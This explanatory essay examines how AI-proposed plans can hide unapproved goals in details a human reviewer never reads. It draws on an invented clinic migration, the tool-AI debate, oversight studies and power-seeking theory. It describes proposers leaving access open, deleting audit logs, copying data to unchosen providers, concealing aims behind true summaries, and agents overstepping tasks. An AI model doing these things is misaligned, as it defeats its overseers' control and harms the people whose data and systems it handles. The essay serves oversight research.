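# How the details of AI-generated plans can carry goals that no human approved

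## What a person approves when an AI proposes a plan

Many AI systems now write plans that a person has to approve before they are carried out. A coding assistant lists the changes it would make to a program and waits for approval. A travel assistant chooses flights and a hotel and asks before it books them. Typically, someone makes a request, and the system searches through possible plans, ranks them and writes a short description of the one it ranks highest. Once the person approves, the system, another system or a member of staff carries out the plan.

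The *proposer* is the AI system that writes the plan. The *reviewer* is the person who approves, rejects or edits it, usually based on the *plan summary*, a short description of the plan. The *plan details* are every step, parameter and choice that the summary leaves open or does not mention. Plans for serious work can run to hundreds of steps, so most of what will happen is in the details. A proposer can meet the request and write a summary in which every line is true, but still choose details that serve some other goal.

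### A clinic moves its records

Take an invented clinic that asks an AI system to move its patient records to a new system over a weekend. The plan has 400 steps. The practice manager, who is the reviewer, gets eight lines:

1. Close the old system to staff on Friday evening.
2. Back up all patient records.
3. Set up the new system and its user accounts.
4. Transfer the records overnight.
5. Check the transferred records for errors.
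6. Reconnect the laboratory and the pharmacy.
7. Clean up the old system and switch it off.
8. Open as usual on Monday, within the agreed budget.

The manager checks the price and the Monday opening. Both look fine, so she approves the plan. These are the *reviewed attributes*, the features of a plan's outcome that the reviewer checks.

Sixty of the 400 steps are choices among four options, any of which a competent administrator would approve, such as when to start a transfer, which archive format to use, or which company should store a backup. A *refinement* is one complete set of details that fits a given summary, so each way of settling the 60 choices gives a different refinement of the same eight-line summary. The manager has in effect approved all of these refinements without knowing which one she will get.

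In the plan the clinic manager gets, an administrator account that the AI opened for the move stays open after Sunday. The backup includes a second copy of the records, stored with an outside provider that the AI picked. The clean-up deletes the old system's logs, which show who opened which patient's file and when. These steps are consistent with the summary, and each has a reasonable explanation. Someone may need the account on Monday if something breaks, a second copy protects against a failed transfer, and old logs take up storage. But the account could also be used to get back into the system, the second copy gives business to a company nobody at the clinic chose, and without the logs an inquiry into a privacy breach would have little evidence. The manager can't tell from the steps alone which explanation is right.

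*Goal content* is the details of a plan that depend on the proposer's objective, rather than on the request or the summary. A *swap test* identifies them by keeping the request and summary fixed, changing the proposer or its objective, and checking which details change. Suppose a proposer whose only objective is a safe move closes the account on Sunday night, while one whose objective includes winning the clinic's maintenance contract leaves it open. The open account is then goal content, but the order of the transfer isn't if both proposers move the appointment tables before the billing tables. Goal content isn't necessarily sinister, since a strong objective of protecting privacy would also affect the details.

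### The exchange over "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made an early case that an arrangement of this kind would be safe. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records his telephone and email debate with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate. In an email of 18 May 2011, Karnofsky wrote the system out as a few lines of code, using Google Maps as the model. One function turns the user's input into a scoring rule. A loop then goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, reports the best action, and nothing in the program carries it out. Karnofsky explained that the report would break the action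 into parts and show predictions for different times and under different parameters.

Karnofsky thought the danger lay mainly with the user. A greedy or malicious person could do terrible things with such a system, but he thought it would be safe in the hands of someone well-meaning. Tallinn replied that even a system that only answers questions may have implicit goals, and that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions that maximize something. He also worried about side effects of the calculation itself, for instance if the system took over extra computing resources to finish it. Karnofsky answered that people predict the consequences of actions without performing them, and that he saw no reason why a program could not do the same.

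In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Karnofsky described a tool AI and an agent AI as each working in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. He argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximize anything, so there is no reason to expect its summary to deceive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the label "tool AI" to these discussions but says the idea is probably older.

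Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) criticized Karnofsky's loop on the institute's behalf in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A real planner cannot go through every possible action, and Google Maps does not check every route. An engineer might build it with weighted A*, a search method that trades some quality for speed. The method guarantees that its route is worse than the best one by at most a known factor, but which of the routes within that margin it returns depends on the exact algorithm. For general problems, there is no hope of finding the single best answer, so the planner returns a good one. Which good answer it returns depends partly on the stated goal and partly on whatever makes some answers easier for that system to find.

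The clinic's 60 open choices are a margin of this sort. The request does not settle them, so something else must. It might be an objective, or equally the order in which the search happened to try the options, so a detail that nobody asked for is not by itself evidence of a hidden aim. For the same reason, the swap test is cleaner when the clinic keeps the same system and changes only its objective. If the details then change consistently over a few runs, repeated to allow for chance, that points to the objective. Bringing in another company's system also changes the search method, so some details will differ for that reason alone.

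Yudkowsky also denied that `report` was a trivial step. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of possible continuations. One could require plans to be understandable, but then the report's effect on its reader becomes part of what the system optimizes. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

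A simpler example of the problem with the clinic's deleted logs came up in the comments under his reply. Suppose a plan frees a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A system that doesn't know people value music has no reason to list this among the plan's effects. If it instead lists every change to every file, the list will be too long to read. So something has to select the effects worth reporting, and whatever selects them needs a good model of what people care about.

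Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with this all the time. He couldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map shows him what he needs to know. For more powerful systems, he suggested a fixed printing routine plus a tool for asking how a plan would affect any given thing. The tool would help a manager who thinks to ask about the logs. Yudkowsky objected that such a question really means "what are the effects I care about?", so the system would still have to work out which effects matter to the person asking.

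Karnofsky's point is stronger now than when he made it, because current language models can write a fluent account of a plan on request and readily recognize that people value their music. But a route map is an unusually favorable example, since it shows every turn and most drivers care about little beyond time, distance and tolls. Eight lines cannot show all 400 steps of the clinic's plan, so the selection problem remains there even if the proposer has an excellent model of the manager's concerns.

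Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what exactly one gains when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. At least part of the answer is easy to state when the human approves a summary. The verdict depends only on the summary, so every refinement of that summary gets the same verdict. Approval screens out plans whose summaries the reviewer dislikes, such as a plan to close the clinic for a week, but it does not screen among the refinements of a summary she likes. To do that, she would have to read the details or ask about them, and how often reviewers do so is an empirical question.

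### Machines that plan and people who choose

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave a much larger role to the arrangement in which an AI proposes plans and a person approves them. He argued against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He described instead a broad collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including planning. In his worked example, design engineering, the system discusses with a client what to build, turns the client's wishes into a formal specification, then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs against objectives and constraints, some of which are tacit.

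In Drexler's account, people keep the strategic decisions. He argued that they would gain little by handing them over, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and quality matters more than speed in high-level strategy. Even under time pressure, a decision maker could scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". In a later essay on what he called "open agencies", Drexler divided the work further. Generative models propose many different plans, other systems critique the plans and help choose among them, and still others carry out the chosen plan in increments, with budgets and schedules.

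A menu of plans short enough to scan contains only summaries, so the person choosing from it doesn't read the details. Drexler recognized that an adviser optimizing for results has reason to distort costs and risks so that the client says yes. He proposed optimizing the advice for what happens *if* the client accepts it, so that the adviser gains nothing from persuasion.

A little notation shows how far the remedy reaches. Let *s* be the summary and *d* the details. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the reviewer accepts after reading *s*, *V*(*s*, *d*) the plan's score, on whatever measure the adviser optimizes, if it goes ahead, and *V*₀ the score if she refuses. The manipulative adviser maximizes

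*p*(*s*) · *V*(*s*, *d*) + (1 − *p*(*s*)) · *V*₀

and so, whenever the plan scores better than a refusal, it gains from a summary that raises *p*(*s*). Drexler's adviser maximizes *V*(*s*, *d*) alone. The two can choose different summaries. But fix the summary, and as long as acceptance has some chance, both choose the same details, because the reviewer does not read *d* and her answer cannot depend on it. If *V* gives some weight to business for one storage provider, the adviser with no incentive to manipulate will put that provider into the plan just as surely as the other one.

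Drexler conceded something close to this when he noted that avoiding options that meet an objective in a perverse way depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. For the assessment, he looked to competing proposals, independent review, adversarial testing, and predictive models of human concerns that could focus scarce human attention. Competing proposals look especially useful here, since several plans for one request make a swap test possible, provided that someone compares the details and not only the summaries. Relying on models of human concerns is more awkward, because it leaves Yudkowsky's selection problem to another AI system, whose selection also needs checking.

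Drexler wrote in a footnote to the later essay that plan descriptions have to be interpretable by the systems that act on them and may be interpretable by humans "with caveats". He added that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is a sensible rule against obscure plans, but anyone with some training could read each of the 400 steps in the clinic's plan. The manager also has a clinic to run and is unlikely to have time to read them all.

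### How goals get into the details

Goal content can enter a plan like the clinic's in four ways:

- Some subgoals help with almost any objective, so the account stays open because access may prove useful later.
- Pressure on the reviewed attributes pushes costs elsewhere, so the logs go because storage costs money and nobody checks for logs.
- Training leaves a model with preferences, so one provider gets the second copy ahead of three others that would have done as well.
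- A proposer deliberately conceals an aim that the reviewer would reject, and picks both the details and the wording of the summary so that she does not ask.

An *instrumental subgoal* is something a system pursues because it helps reach another goal. Money, access and time are the usual examples. A *side effect* is a consequence of the plan that is not part of the stated goal, such as the clinic losing any record of who opened which file. A side effect can occur without anyone intending it. Unlike deliberate concealment, neither requires an intent to deceive.

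A reviewer who wants more than eight lines can ask for smaller pieces or a better summary. *Decomposition* means splitting a plan, or a judgement about it, into pieces small enough for a person to check. The manager might go through the 400 steps ten at a time, or pass those that involve security to a specialist. A better summary would have higher *coverage*, the share of a plan's actions that a summary or report mentions or lets a reader infer. Coverage counts every action equally, so a summary could cover 390 of the clinic's 400 steps and leave out the ten that deal with the account, the second copy and the logs.

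## How much of a plan reviewers read and what they miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes asks users to approve a whole plan. While it works, it also asks permission for single actions, such as running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests.

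People seem to engage with plans much more than with single steps, but neither rate shows what they noticed. A user who rejects a plan may have spotted a bad step deep inside it, or may have disliked the first line and stopped reading. The 3% rejection rate is also hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests concern safe, routine commands. A user could approve 97% of them after reading every request carefully or without reading any. Testing whether users read carefully requires giving them a request they ought to refuse.

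### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew the work only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed the dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

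Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode let through, so human review added almost nothing to the automated check here. The other 110 dangerous commands got past both.

Anthropic published these figures to support its upcoming change to make auto mode the default for most of its paying users. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had little to lose if something broke, so someone protecting their own company's database might look more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the planted command was obvious. Low stakes also do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the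 start of a session. The 13.6% is best treated as a rough figure for people working through a stream of requests, and the rate could be much higher or lower in other settings.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who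 follow that advice will do their riskiest work under manual approval, which could explain some of the gap even if both kinds of checking were equally good.

An automated check that looks at every action also has to work out what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the check on 52 real cases in which the company's assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the assistant took this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. Line 7 of the clinic's summary, "Clean up the old system and switch it off", would similarly leave it unclear whether anyone had approved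 deleting the logs. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

Many users have stopped reading permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that users who keep approving requests may do so from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, not from growing trust. Permission requests also do not reliably stop an agent that oversteps its task. In one arm of a user study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching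 actions that went ahead.

Users can read a request and still miss what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. A person can therefore approve even a single step without seeing the details of what it does.

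### A correct plan with a wrong choice inside it

Permission requests interrupt people in the middle of other work. A reviewer with a single plan to read might do better, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something close to this. In the study, 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, to do six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a booking service.

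Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, and some could check each action and correct it. Combining the two gave four groups:

| Plan | Actions | Participants | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Success on task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Automatic | 63 | 3.8 | 6% |
| Fixed | Participant checks each one | 64 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Editable | Automatic | 61 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Editable | Participant checks each one | 60 | 3.7 | 22% |

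Three of the six tasks began with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. One flawed plan put the two currency trades the user wanted into a single main step. Because the assistant could take only one action per main step, it made the first trade and skipped the second. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number. The television repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's available actions, and in the researchers' example, the assistant responded by sending the repair request again.

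The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. In the two groups with fixed plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones. Averaged over the three tasks of each kind, trust was about 87% for both flawed and correct plans, so a participant's approval was almost useless for predicting whether a plan would work. He and colleagues think the flawed plans seemed plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant reported leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine".

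Letting participants edit the plans did not fix this. Of the 121 who could make changes, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan a little, from a quality score of 2.0 to about 2.35, and 10% to 13% of them completed both trades, which nobody with a fixed plan did. But they made the correct plans worse, lowering their scores from a perfect 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. On average, editing slightly lowered plan quality. Asking people to review more therefore has a real downside, mostly for plans that were already correct.

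Task 6 is the most relevant to unread details because its plan was correct. The user wanted a week in Japan with a list of sights, a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October, and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. The plan's three main steps were to work out possible itineraries, choose one, and book the hotels. The second step included asking the user to select a route, but the assistant filled in route 1 itself when it carried out that step. Only route 2 matched the request, and the assistant then based the hotel booking on the wrong route.

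About 81% of participants with a fixed plan trusted this one, and rightly. Nothing in the plan needed editing, so being able to edit it didn't help. Only 3% to 6% of participants got the right trip without a check on each action, compared with 22% to 23% with one, because some of them noticed the route and corrected it. The task still failed for the other three quarters or so, even though the assistant had shown them the choice before acting on it.

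The trips with route 1 and route 2 are two refinements of the same approved plan. There is no sign that the assistant had an objective that favored route 1, so this was an ordinary mistake and not goal content. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the route with the request. Comparing the clinic's second copy of the records with its request would reveal no problem, since a backup with any of four providers fits the request.

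Current models would probably choose the right route far more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so the success rates are out of date. The participants were also crowd workers with no trip to take, who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. A family planning its own holiday would surely check the route more carefully. But better models still make choices within a plan's steps that the plan itself doesn't specify, and they may make people less inclined to check those choices.

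### More to review per reviewer

Reviewers also have more to review than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

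The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore about doubled, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, so reviewers handled nearly all of the extra load by approving without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

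Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. After controlling for author, month and size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to adoption. The problem was that there were too many changes to review carefully. A reviewer with time for three careful reviews a month still did three, and approved the other changes without one.

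The share of changes that the company's developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes. That counts against a sudden drop in quality, at least at this company, which was unusually keen on AI. It is much weaker evidence about choices that nobody read, because developers reverse a change when they notice it causing trouble. The clinic's open administrator account would cause none until someone misused it.

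### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this situation in human organizations long before AI systems proposed plans. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board but often little control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their interests are similar enough, she does better to accept his proposal than to risk choosing something worse.

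Their model can be written with the clinic manager as the superior and the AI system as the subordinate. Several projects are available, and at first neither party knows what any of them is worth. Let *m* be the chance that the manager finds out, *a* the chance that the AI does, and *B* the value to her of the project that she would choose if informed. If the AI's favorite project goes ahead instead, she gets α*B* on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Finding out costs her effort *g*(*m*), which rises ever more steeply as *m* increases. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

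*m* · *B* + (1 − *m*) · *a* · α · *B* − *g*(*m*)

The first term covers the case where the manager is informed and picks her own favorite. The second covers the case where she is uninformed, the AI is informed, and she approves its proposal. This case has probability (1 − *m*) · *a*, and in it the AI has real authority, even though the manager could have said no. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead, because a blind choice could be disastrous.

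A little more effort to become informed is worth (1 − *a*α)*B* to her, the difference between what she would get by choosing for herself and by going along with the AI. Suppose the AI always knows the options, so that *a* = 1, and α is 0.95. Informing herself is then worth at most 5% of the project's value, and she would have to read 400 steps to do it. If she has many other plans to review, she has less time for each and will read even less. Aghion and Tirole concluded that an overloaded superior loses effective control and involuntarily endorses many projects that are not the best for her. On this account, a busy reviewer will rubber-stamp plans from a capable and mostly trustworthy proposer for good reasons rather than out of laziness, and those reasons get stronger as the proposer becomes more capable.

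In the model, this loss of control also has a benefit, because a human subordinate puts more work into his proposals when he expects them to stand. Probably little of this benefit carries over to AI, since there is no obvious reason for a language model to search harder for a good plan when the manager is unlikely to overrule it.

A manager who approves a plan from a summary is partly informed, whereas the manager in the model is either fully informed or fully ignorant. She knows the price and the Monday opening, so she has real authority over those, but she has only formal authority over the 60 open choices. She also can't observe α directly and has to estimate it from experience, mostly of the attributes she checks. After three projects that finish on time and within budget, she may reasonably trust the proposer more, but she will have learned little about how it picks storage providers.

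### The odds of catching two bad steps

The clinic plan allows a rough calculation of how much reading would help. Suppose that two of the 400 steps, the one that leaves the account open and the one that deletes the logs, are steps the manager would refuse if she noticed what they did. Let *r* be the share of steps that she reads, chosen at random, and *q* the chance that she catches a bad step when she reads it. The chance that she catches at least one of the two is

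1 − (1 − *r* · *q*)²

We can use the 13.6% from the Claude Code experiment for *q*. If she reads a random tenth of the plan, 40 steps, she has a 1.36% chance of catching any particular bad step and about a 2.7% chance of catching at least one of the two. If she reads all 400, the chance of catching at least one rises to only about 25%.

This assumes that catching or missing one bad step does not change her chance of catching the other, and that *q* stays the same from the first step to the last. Both assumptions are doubtful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or whether one person in seven catches them all. In the second case, a complete reading would find the bad steps only 13.6% of the time, because a manager who misses one will miss the other too. Fatigue matters about as much. If she catches 17% of bad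 steps among the first 50 and 5% after that, and the two bad steps could be anywhere, she has about a 13% chance of catching at least one in a complete reading.

The value of *q* for this plan could be higher or lower. The manager may find bad steps easier to notice because it is her own clinic and she can read the plan in one sitting without repeated interruptions. But they may also be harder to notice, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an account left open until Monday has a sensible explanation. The calculation also treats each bad step as bad by itself, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions that are acceptable individually can together do something the user has forbidden.

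She could do much better by choosing steps by topic instead of at random. If she sampled only from the 40 steps that deal with accounts, logs and outside companies, and both bad steps were among them, her chance of catching at least one would rise from 2.7% to about 25% for the same amount of reading. But she would have to know which kinds of step to look for, and the summary mentions neither logs nor outside storage.

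## Subgoals and resources that serve almost any objective

A manager can start by looking for steps that would help a proposer whatever its objective. Leaving the clinic's administrator account open is one such step, because it would help a proposer make repairs, get a maintenance contract or copy patient records.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this kind of observation into a general claim about AI. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), summarizes his claim that agents with almost any goal will converge on a set of "basic drives", such as acquiring resources, that increase their influence and freedom of action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea *instrumental convergence*.

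### Why plans for different ends share steps

Most steps in a plan have prerequisites. Moving a file requires permission to read it, hiring a courier requires money, and a long calculation requires a computer that stays on. These prerequisites fall into a few kinds, so plans for very different goals share many early steps.

Plans also go wrong, often in ways nobody predicted. The usual protection is slack, meaning a bit more money, time, storage or access than the plan needs. Because slack guards against unknown problems, a planner can add it without knowing much about the goal. Protection from interruption is similarly general. A half-finished plan rarely achieves its goal, so anything that makes a plan harder to stop makes it more likely to succeed.

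A plan may keep resources after the work is done, often just because giving them back is an extra step. Suppose a proposer scores plans only by the chance that the clinic opens on time on Monday. That chance is 95% if the account closes on Sunday night and 98% if it stays open, because the AI can then log in and repair a last-minute fault. The proposer leaves the account open for those three percentage points. It has no use for the account after Monday, but it also has no reason to close it, because its score doesn't include the risk of a break-in months later.

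Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model mathematically how agents acquire resources. The model's world consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among them, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources it yields. An agent that cares about only one region still has a reason to harvest the others if they yield more resources than harvesting them uses. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* gives the example of an agent that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and so wants a great deal of computing power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results based on such specific rules give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

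A swap test can also miss subgoals that the proposers share. Suppose the clinic gets plans from three proposers. One favors a maintenance contract, one favors a research project, and one aims only for the Monday opening. All three plans leave the account open, so comparing them doesn't reveal the subgoal. To expose it, the clinic needs at least one proposer whose objective penalizes leftover access.

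### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied when a choice that keeps more options open is best for most objectives. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. An objective in such a world assigns a reward to being in each state.

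The clinic's account is a small example of their result. On Sunday night, the AI can close the account, which leads to one end state, or leave it open and later choose among three others, which are using it for repairs, using it to prepare a sales pitch, or never using it again. The example assumes that the AI can't reopen a closed account, always makes the best choice for its objective, and cares only about the end state. There are 24 ways to assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states. Closing the account is best in the 6 that give the closed account the top value, and leaving it open is best in the other 18.

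The proof relies on swapping values. In any order where the closed account has the top value, exchanging its value with that of the unused account makes leaving the account open the best choice. So each of the 6 objectives that favor closing has a partner that favors leaving the account open. Another 12 objectives also favor leaving it open but have no such partner.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of worlds, most objectives favor the choice that leaves more options open. By "most" they mean that, for any objective, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the choice with more options as favor the other one. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Most objectives favor entering a room over shutting down, because a shut-down agent has only one possible future.

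They also defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each later step relative to the one before it. The average is over the possible objectives. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, closing the clinic's account gives a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and leaving it open gives 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

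An action that brings more power than another isn't always the best choice for more objectives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small world where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The first is best for only a third of objectives and the second for two thirds, because gaining the extra power is a detour for most of them.

The theorems also hold only under fairly strict conditions. The agent has to act optimally, which learned systems rarely do in complicated settings. The larger set of options has to contain a relabeled copy of the smaller one. And choosing one option has to rule out the others. If the AI could reopen the account on Monday, closing it on Sunday would give up very little. Turner and colleagues also count every rearrangement of an objective equally, although they acknowledge that designers usually try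 to specify a good objective. They add that it may still be hard to specify objectives that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Random plans and real planners

Rob Bensinger's 2023 MIRI essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes a far more alarming claim about plans. Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a simulation of a complete human brain on a computer).

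Bensinger thinks that carrying out a plan capable of achieving something very hard would very probably kill everyone. Success takes dangerous knowledge and abilities, and it is more likely if the plan gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Both put people at risk, because they need resources to live, their bodies are resources too, and they might build a rival AI. Bensinger grants that some successful plans would be harmless, but not the vast majority. On this view the danger is in the plan itself, so a reviewer couldn't assume a plan was safe just because the system proposing it has no goals of its own.

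How much this matters for an ordinary plan depends on two factors. Among plans that succeed,

odds that a plan seizes resources = odds among all candidate plans × (success rate with seizing ÷ success rate without)

For a superhumanly ambitious goal, the second factor could be enormous. If one in a million modest plans works, but one in a hundred works when the plan also takes over every computer within reach, the factor is 10,000. A competent plan for the clinic might work 95% of the time without extra resources, so its factor can't be more than about 1.05. Most plans that people approve today are much more like the clinic's.

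The first factor depends on where the candidate plans come from, and no real planner draws them at random from all the plans anyone could write. Language models learn from human writing, and human plans for moving a clinic's records hardly ever involve seizing other people's computers.

Bensinger anticipated this objection. He argues that machine learning produces powerful search processes that are closer, in the ways that matter, to random sampling than to a society of brilliant humans. He also thinks that a system trained to imitate people doesn't have to be like a person inside, just as a good model of clouds doesn't have to be a cloud. If imitation training produced a system that could invent brain emulation, he would expect that system to be an alien optimizer that happens to be good at imitation.

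Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more optimistic about what systems learn from examples. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, people might make serious omissions when they try to write down human values, while systems that learn those values from data might not. Grace also points out that a system can reliably push toward a goal in familiar situations without taking every opportunity to advance it. She imagines software that plans how to increase a shop's profits but never tries to control the customers' brains, because it didn't learn that kind of behavior.

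Grace's picture seems closer to the truth for present-day planners, but it offers little reassurance about the clinic's account. People who move computer systems often ask for more access than they need and forget to give it back, and a planner that imitates them well will do the same.

Bensinger's thought experiment also assumes that we know nothing about the plan except that it would work. A real reviewer can demand more information, and resources are among the easier things to check. The clinic manager could ask for a list of every account, permission, payment and outside copy of the records that will exist on Monday, and compare it with Friday's list. She would spot the open account without reading 400 steps. This check would help much less with a plan that relies on science nobody understands, and reviewers often miss problems even in plans they could understand.

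Some AI safety researchers worry about how an AI searches for a plan, as well as about the plan itself. Suppose someone asks an AI to design microscopic machines that nobody knows how to build. Besides listing and scoring designs, the AI has to choose which papers to read and which ideas to test, and it may have to stop to learn some chemistry. It pursues these subgoals before there is any plan to approve. Reading another paper is harmless enough, but taking over more computers would also help the search. The researchers worry that nobody knows how to build a powerful planner that will reliably stick to harmless subgoals.

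This is a more detailed version of Tallinn's 2011 worry that an AI might take over extra computing resources to finish a calculation. Approving or rejecting the finished plan can't prevent this, because the search is over by then. Limiting the planner's tools helps more. For example, the clinic could let the AI read the old system's settings while it plans but not change anything. The clinic's plan also isn't very hard to find, so the search needs few such subgoals.

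### How strong the convergence has to be

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states the larger worry. Intelligent agents that plan strategically will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, and people could permanently lose theirs as a result. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that arguments like this run together three different claims:

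- Certain things, such as money or power, would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the last claim on his list. In a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he had already raised five challenges to the theorems.

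One of his objections is about the counting in the theorems. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the two-room example with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. The network now offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same theorem most objectives favor entering it and never leaving. Similarly, if we split "closed" in the clinic example into ten end states, one for each possible minute of closing, then closing the account is best for 10 in 13 objectives, up from 1 in 4. A defender of the theorem can answer that no sensible agent would care about the minute, but then the result depends on what agents actually care about, which we can't learn by counting states.

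Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their objectives. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he could not easily have acquired them. An AI system that learns values from reasonably good training data might not easily acquire them either.

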